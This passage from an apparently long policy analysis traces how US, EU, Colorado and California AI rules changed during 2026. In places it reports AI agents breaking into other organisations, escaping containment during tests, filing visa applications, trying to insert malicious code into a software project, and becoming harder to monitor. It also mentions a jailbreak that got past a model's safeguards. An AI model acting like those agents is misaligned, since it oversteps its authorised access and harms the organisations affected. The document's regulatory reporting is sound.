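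But Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, and nobody outside the government can check the government's case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticizes Commerce for publishing neither the directive nor its reasons. Some critics suspected a grudge, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The suspicion is understandable, but two weeks later the administration also sought limits on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

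The end of the affair is easier to judge than the beginning. After officials named a flaw, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI, a public body, tested the new safeguards, and the government dropped the controls. This was the closest federal policy came in these years to a correction made for technical reasons.

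The episode also shows the limits of pre-release testing. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. Another company still found a way around them within days. A regulator that examines models only before release will miss what outsiders discover afterwards, unless somebody is required to report it.

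Officials then had no agreed way to decide how much a jailbreak mattered. A source told Axios that a common severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Under Biden's reporting duty, officials would have learned what companies found in their own tests, but they would still have had to decide which findings were bad enough to justify a recall. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The criteria are sensible, but the companies writing them make products that might be recalled.

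Just Security thinks Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials often use this power to stop chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but they had never applied it to every foreigner. Just Security suspects that without wider AI rules, Commerce has no better tool. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

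### GPT-5.6 and a voluntary request

OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Axios called it the first such request the US government had made before a launch. The review process required by the June order was not due until 1 August, so officials had no set procedure to follow.

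The release of GPT-5.6 still resembled the order's plan. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and on 9 July, 13 days later, it released the model to everyone. That was far quicker than the draft's 90 days would have allowed.

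Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Axios reported that officials had approved the companies in the preview. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, and it described the arrangement as voluntary. After Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had lifted the restrictions, a White House official disputed that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company didn't need one.

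This is legally correct, but Fable was still off the market when OpenAI agreed to the preview, and any company could see what had happened to a developer that resisted. OpenAI said a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the process "very productive" and said companies needed to be confident in their safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

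The administration described the delay as a precaution. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that officials believed a slower release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model. This is a sound reason for a short delay, particularly so soon after Mythos. The government did not publish what it tested or found, so it is unknown whether the 13 days achieved anything. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites Axios, which reported only that clearance followed technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

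### A framework few people can read

The White House said it finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order made the benchmark and the threshold secret but did not classify the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

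Most of what is known comes from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August or were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Only a few employees may use a model during the 30-day review, and the host must keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who opens it. Officials from several offices share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

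The framework excludes open models, whose weights cannot be recalled once published. This does little harm as long as the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, which a company can switch off in an afternoon, as Anthropic did with Fable. If an open model acquired those abilities, the government would have no agreed process for examining it before release.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country cannot have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. They accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for security,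 but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

Groups that agree on little else signed this letter, and their worry is reasonable. Large companies commented on the draft, while many of their smaller rivals have not seen the result. That gave the large companies an opportunity for entry-barrier capture, but it does not show that any of them used it. Some smaller companies did attend the August meeting, and the framework may spare others from review altogether. The secrecy also creates a problem for regulatory agility. If officials raise the threshold next year, outsiders will not know about the change, let alone whether new evidence or a developer's complaint prompted it.

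### The summer's incidents and the Accord

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then confirmed that its own models had broken into other organisations three times. The developers themselves had thus provided evidence that their internal controls were too weak. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower development. According to the news agency AP, some critics saw this as an attempt to please investors before the two companies sold shares to the public. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

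On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems or gain unintended access. An internal team and then an external auditor will check that these controls work, and a board committee will receive the reports.

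The first promise directly addresses the summer's incidents, and in that respect the Accord followed evidence. The Accord's form reflects the administration's preference for leaving the industry to itself. The text is 308 words long and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When AP asked how officials would monitor compliance, the White House did not answer directly, saying that it was working with industry to balance innovation and security.

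Sarah Myers West, a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told AP that Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023 had at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators they hire, a risk that applies to the Accord's auditors.

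Not everyone in the industry wanted an agreement this weak. Anthropic had argued in June for turning such rules into "strong regulation" that applied equally to every frontier developer. Its motives may have been partly commercial, since strict rules might suit a rich company with a large safety staff. The venture capitalists whom AP heard celebrating the government's hands-off approach in San Francisco wanted something quite different from Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's lawyers are also uneasy, on competition grounds, about the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards together.

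### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the head of the FTC, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the government's personnel office. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force discussed no new laws or rules.

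In October Anthropic disclosed another incident, in which its agents had interfered with US government websites. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. The Force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of the leaders began to design a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 17 October Clayton said the visa case showed why the Force was considering making such reports compulsory.

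This is a clear example of evidence influencing policy, and the administration responded within days. Clayton's idea is also a partial return to the approach Trump abandoned on his first day in office. Biden required companies to report their tests, and Clayton's idea is to require them to report their accidents. Both policies would give the government a right to information that companies now mostly provide voluntarily. Clayton has so far said only that he is considering the idea.

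The Accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when members of the Force met the six companies. According to the White House statement carried by CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the promises easier to check, but each company will hire its own auditor, and missing a deadline will not break any law.

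### What another signature could undo

Trump ended Biden's reporting duty in one day, and he or a successor could end the June framework and the Force just as fast. The June order provides that nobody can enforce it against the government in court, so a company or citizen harmed by its repeal would have no case under it. A president could even drop the clause against licensing, which was meant to protect the industry.

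Some powers are more durable because they come from statutes. The export law that Commerce seems to have used against Fable will still exist whatever happens to the June order. So will the consumer protection law behind the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which the agency announced after the Accord. But the president decides how officials use the export law, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss the FTC commissioners who apply the consumer protection law.

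Federal policy in 2026 was agile. The government prepared an order within six weeks of the Mythos announcement, reversed the Fable directive in 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 in 13 days. That agility also let the president drop the draft on the morning he was due to sign it, and it has left companies unsure what officials will want next. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" about the vetting process.

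Congress could settle some of this, but it has passed no comprehensive AI safety law. The Accord suggests only that turning its steps into legislation may make sense "over time". The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would write similar duties into law, was before Congress in the autumn of 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Force's report is due by the middle of February. If the new Congress does not act on it, any reporting system the Force designs will depend on the president's continued interest.

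## The EU AI Act: delayed duties and surviving powers

An American president could end federal AI policy with a signature, but changing the main parts of the EU's AI Act requires votes by both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Act is therefore a good test of the claim that binding laws resist pressure better than flexible ones. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed the Act's strictest duties for sensitive uses of AI, six days before many of them were due to begin. They kept the duties on the most powerful models, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines.

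### Duties on uses and duties on models

The postponed duties depend on what people use AI for. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. The second covers AI safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Companies that build these systems must control errors and bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee them.

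The duties on general-purpose models fall on the developer, however its customers use the model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a very large scale, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

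The systemic-risk duties matter most for overseeing frontier AI, but the postponement still affects that oversight because a company can build a hiring tool on a frontier model. Job applicants will have to wait for the Act's protection.

### How the postponement happened

Under the original Act, the duties for sensitive uses would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing these dates in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. vbw (2026), a Bavarian business association, compares the draft agreement with each institution's opening position in a table dated the following day. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU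 AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The duties for sensitive uses will now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for products on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original Act took more than three years. The Act is therefore easier to amend than it looks, at least when the amendment gives companies more time.

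The Commission had first proposed that the duties start six months (for sensitive uses) or twelve months (for products) after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 would have been the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and guidance and made those dates fixed. If the standards are ready in January 2027, the duties on hiring tools will still not start until December, whereas under the Commission's plan they could have started in July.

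The trigger would have ended the delay soon after the reason for it disappeared, as a correction should. But it would also have let the Commission decide when its own preparations were good enough, and companies would not have had a known date to plan for. The legislators' preference for fixed dates is understandable, but it means the length of the delay no longer depends on evidence.

For some products, the delay will also last beyond the new deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms a grace period for systems already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Each month of postponement allows more products to qualify. The grace period may matter more for a machine that stays the same for ten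 years than for software that developers update constantly.

### Late standards or outside pressure

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards were late. These standards turn broad duties, such as making a system accurate enough, into requirements an engineer can test, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline of the end of April 2025. The European Parliament and Council wrote that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs" and was not justified. They also blamed countries' slowness in setting up national authorities to enforce the rules.

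That second reason is awkward, because the member states were responsible for setting up those authorities, and their governments then voted in the Council for a delay they had helped make necessary.

The other explanation is pressure from governments and companies. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended pausing the high-risk rules. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany asked for a 12-month delay. President Trump had also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought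 unfair to American companies.

The order of events counts against the official explanation. The standards bodies had already missed their deadline when the Commission refused a pause in July, so their lateness alone had not changed its mind. The Commission could fairly answer that in July it still hoped to have the standards in time and by November it didn't, but pressure on the Commission had also grown between those dates.

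The scope of the delay supports the official explanation. The Commission postponed the duties that lacked technical standards. The companies had also asked in their letter for a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission kept those. They did not depend on the missing standards, because developers could use a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

The scope of the delay is also the best evidence against Washington's influence, because the EU kept the duties on the most powerful models, which fall mainly on American companies. Pressure from European manufacturers is a more plausible cause, since the high-risk duties would have fallen on many of them. The open letter and the French and German request both show that these manufacturers had powerful support.

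Some changes in the Omnibus were unrelated to late standards. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The legislators justified this with "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on the burden for small firms, but the law's explanation gives no figures. They also simplified the registration of some systems and moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime into separate rules for machines, which are supposed to provide equivalent protection by August 2028.

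In November 2025, 127 civil-society organisations and trade unions warned that the Commission's wider digital package, which covered privacy law as well as AI, would be the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The National Law Review disagrees about the AI part, pointing out that the Act's core requirements are unchanged. Both can be right, because the requirements stay the same but apply too late to help an applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects in 2027.

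The new start dates seem to me too favourable to industry to be only a correction, but the missing standards were a real problem that needed solving.

The weakened duty on staff training looks more like a rollback. It would be harder to call either change capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because elected legislators made both openly. The legislators' evidence was about the cost of complying, and nothing had shown that high-risk systems were safer than the Act assumed. They postponed duties, as Colorado's legislators had, rather than use an alternative such as a sunset clause, under which the duties would have begun on time and expired unless renewed.

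The same law made parts of the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January into the social network X over such images made with its AI tool Grok. The ban was signed about six months later. Developers of systems already on sale must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

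The European Parliament and Council also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now also oversees products that a developer or its sister companies build on their own models. For these products, Parliament and Council set rules for how the Office inspects premises, accepts binding commitments from companies and imposes fines. The Office will have no high-risk duties to enforce before December 2027, but the bans and the rules on labelling AI content already apply.

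### Preparing for the new dates

The delay is useful only if officials finish the missing work, which they have started. In November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a form that some organisations will have to fill in before using a high-risk system, explaining how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027 and that volunteers can test the form first.

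The Commission's guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties begin. Its guidance for AI in regulated products is due a month earlier. If either is late, companies will be able to repeat their complaint, and legislators have shown that they can grant more time within months.

### The computing threshold

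The threshold for systemic risk is the most important provision for frontier AI that the Commission can change without a new law. A general-purpose model counts as carrying systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception.

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of these chips would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, if they ran at full speed without interruption. Only a few companies could afford that much computing when the legislators wrote the Act.

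The threshold can become too lax for some models and too strict for others. If the computing needed to produce the same abilities halves every year, a model that needed 4 × 10^25 operations in the first year would need 10^25 two years later and 5 × 10^24 a year after that. It would then fall below the threshold but be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer at the frontier. The threshold also counts only the computing used in training, the weakness that Leicht pointed out.

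Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date through delegated acts, which change details of a law under a power given by the legislators. The Commission must consult experts first, and either Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

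This is probably the Act's best tool for revision, because it is much quicker than a new law and still gives the legislators a public chance to object. But the Commission could free several developers from the strictest duties by raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26, and the change would pass unless Parliament or the Council blocked it. The law doesn't require the Commission to show that the exempted models were safe.

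The Omnibus gives the Commission more powers of this kind. The Commission can now limit some of the high-risk duties where another EU product law already protects people equally well, but it must ensure that overall protection does not fall. This condition is sensible, though the Commission will be judging whether its own simplification meets it.

The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The yearly review is frequent enough to catch a new kind of abuse, such as the apps that made fake nude images. The four-year cycle is too slow for frontier models, as the American air-pollution reviews would be. It also lacks the outside check those reviews have, because the Commission both assesses the evidence and proposes the changes.

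### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on powerful models are broad, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells them out. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil-society groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version on 10 July 2025. Companies that voluntarily sign the Code can use it to show that they meet their duties, while those that don't sign have to show this another way.

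The drafts partly support Birhane and colleagues' complaint that the Code became weaker over time. The first draft listed six systemic risks that signatories should assess, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, signatories had to assess only cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights had moved to a separate, optional list. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested.

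The final Code restored some of what the third draft had removed on fundamental rights. Signatories must consider these rights when they identify other risks from their model, but they decide whether any of those risks is serious enough to count as systemic. The drafters also stopped treating the automation of AI research as a separate risk, which seems a worse decision now that companies use their models for a growing share of that work.

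The Code is stricter than the Act on incident reporting. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which a company could interpret loosely. The final Code sets fixed deadlines, so a regulator can easily tell whether a company has missed one. A developer has two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days after a serious cybersecurity breach, and longer for some other kinds of harm.

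The Code's requirement for outside testing is easier to avoid. Signatories must have qualified independent experts evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched for suitable experts and found none. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act still applies to Meta, but the AI Office has to assess separately whether Meta's methods are good enough.

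The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which could have extended the Code to companies that hadn't signed. The legislators explained that codes have "limited legal effect". The change makes the Code easier to revise, since officials only need to assess whether a new version is adequate, but it also leaves them with one less way to deal with a developer that doesn't sign.

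### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. On paper, these powers cover everything effective oversight requires.

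OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". The civil-society groups that wrote to the Commission before the deadline wanted it to act quickly. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, said that the first three to six months of enforcement were "likely to set the tone for years".

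The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set asked developers of advanced models about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training material nor joined informal talks with the Office.

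It is less clear how binding these letters were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI products, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is misleading. But for general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that fails to comply with a request. Refusing would therefore have been risky whatever the title. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the companies replied.

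The summer's incidents raised a harder legal problem, because the Act generally exempts companies' research and testing before a model's release, and the agents had escaped during tests. In October, Euronews asked whether the Act covered such cases (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that officials could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). This reading is reasonable, because a company that cannot contain a model in a test may not know enough about its risks to sell it, but nobody has tested it in court.

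On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, although Bloomberg's sources say it approached them in October. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Because companies can report only what they have noticed, a reporting duty cannot inform the regulator of incidents they miss.

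The Office has few people to judge the answers. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The legislators wrote in the Omnibus that the Office should have adequate staff and money, but left the amount to the budget negotiations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said the enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

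The Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In November, an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and AI researchers, asked for the ability to check companies' claims about computing use and test results. The Commission says it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will need to be very secure, since Wright reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in July, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a real software project.

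By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine under its new powers over general-purpose models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, but the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable within three days of its release. The department's reasons remain secret, whereas the Commission would have to justify a fine under a published law.

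The US government may influence enforcement more than it influenced the Omnibus. After the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Formal proceedings against two of America's leading AI companies could provoke him again. The Commission could avoid a confrontation by moving slowly, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was being politically cautious or thorough.

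If the companies successfully argue that the testing exemption protects them, the Commission will not be able to change the exemption by delegated act, because it is in the main text of the Act. Parliament and the Council would have to amend it. Judging by the Omnibus, they could do so in about eight months if they wanted to.

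## Colorado and California: amending after enactment and narrowing before it

The EU postponed part of a law that was about to apply, and three American states changed course in other ways. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. New York's governor signed a strict bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would soften it early in 2026. No company ever had to obey the strict versions, so none of the three states could see how they worked in practice.

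### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered automated decisions of the kind the EU calls high-risk, such as whether somebody gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It applied to a simple program for sorting job applications, but to a frontier model only if somebody used it for such a decision. The case is still useful for frontier AI because it shows what can happen when a governor signs a rule he already wants to change.

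Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care that their systems did not discriminate, to assess each system's effects every year, and to tell people when a system had helped to reject them. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, reported in *Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act is a Step in the Right Direction* that industry groups campaigned for a veto in the week before Governor Jared Polis signed the law. Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. One of his objections was that it punished discriminatory results whether or not a company had intended them. CDT thought the duties were light, because the yearly assessment was mostly record-keeping and a company could write its own.

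Polis's request let companies infer that the law would probably change, so they had less reason to prepare for it and more reason to lobby. In May 2025 the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, gave up on a bill to soften it because the two sides could not agree. A special session that August only delayed the law's start, from February to 30 June 2026 according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

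The governor convened a working group in the autumn of 2025, and it produced a replacement draft in March 2026. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, arguing that the 2024 law was unconstitutional. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for a longer ban on enforcement (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer.

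Legislators then adopted the working group's framework "largely intact", according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Neither law was therefore in force in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the original.

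### What Colorado dropped and what it kept

The replacement removed the duties to prevent discrimination and kept most of the rights of the person whom a system rejects.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Removed, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management | A standing programme | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Removed |
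| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Required | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correcting personal data | Required | Kept |
| Appeal | Required in some cases | Kept, as review by a trained person who can overrule the system |
| Developer's information | Public summary of its systems and how it tests them for bias | Documents for the companies that use its systems |

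The replacement also covers fewer decisions. The 2024 law covered a system if it was a substantial factor in a decision. The system now has to "materially influence" the decision, which the National Law Review considers a higher bar. General-purpose language models fall outside the law if their makers forbid customers to use them for such decisions and do not market them for that purpose.

A few changes made the law stricter. A contract can no longer protect a company from liability for its own discrimination through such a system. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) adds that the new law has no exemption for small businesses and no safe harbour for companies that follow recognised risk-management standards. The old exemption and safe harbour mainly gave relief from duties that no longer exist, so losing them matters less.

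PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of attention from the technology to its results. This is true only for individual applicants. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60 of every 100 men and 80 of every 100 equally qualified women. Under the new law, each rejected woman could get an explanation, correct her data and ask a person to look again, but no explanation sent to her would reveal the gap. The old law's yearly assessment, which covered all applicants, might have revealed it, and the attorney general could have demanded to see that assessment. Companies assessing their own products could have missed the pattern or played it down, but the old law still gave the state a much better chance of finding it.

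This was a rollback by any definition. It is hard to call it a correction because the evidence for it consisted of predictions about compliance costs. Those predictions may have been right, but the law never ran long enough for anyone to check them. The case for regulatory capture is also weak, since elected legislators of both parties made the change in public and Rodriguez sponsored both the original law and its replacement.

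Colorado could have let the duty to assess begin on time and delayed only the penalties. Companies would have complained about the burden, but the state would have learned how large it was.

### The federal order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The order named Colorado's law as an example, on the grounds that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

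The order could not repeal a state law. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, points out that only Congress or a court can override one, and that neither had done so when Colorado's legislators acted. The timing also counts against crediting Washington, because Polis asked for changes in May 2024, the delay came in August 2025, and the working group started that autumn, all before the order.

The order probably still made a small difference. Legislators who wanted to keep the 2024 law now had to expect lawsuits from the federal government as well as companies, and xAI sued within four months. But New York's governor signed a frontier AI law eight days after the order, so a state could ignore it if its leaders wanted to. Colorado's governor already agreed with much of the criticism.

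### California's vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Legislators softened the bill, partly in response to Anthropic, before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom in the late summer of 2024.

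OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. Opponents mainly argued that the bill would drive developers out of California and discourage anyone from publishing open models. Supporters relied on scientists' warnings about what future models might do, and neither side could cite an accident or a trial as evidence.

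Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He said a law should rest on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts to advise him. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the work.

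The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. Regulators face an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's, and a law can ease it by making companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. This resembles the planned adaptation that McCray and colleagues found in air-pollution policy, with the companies supplying the research.

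### How SB 53 differs

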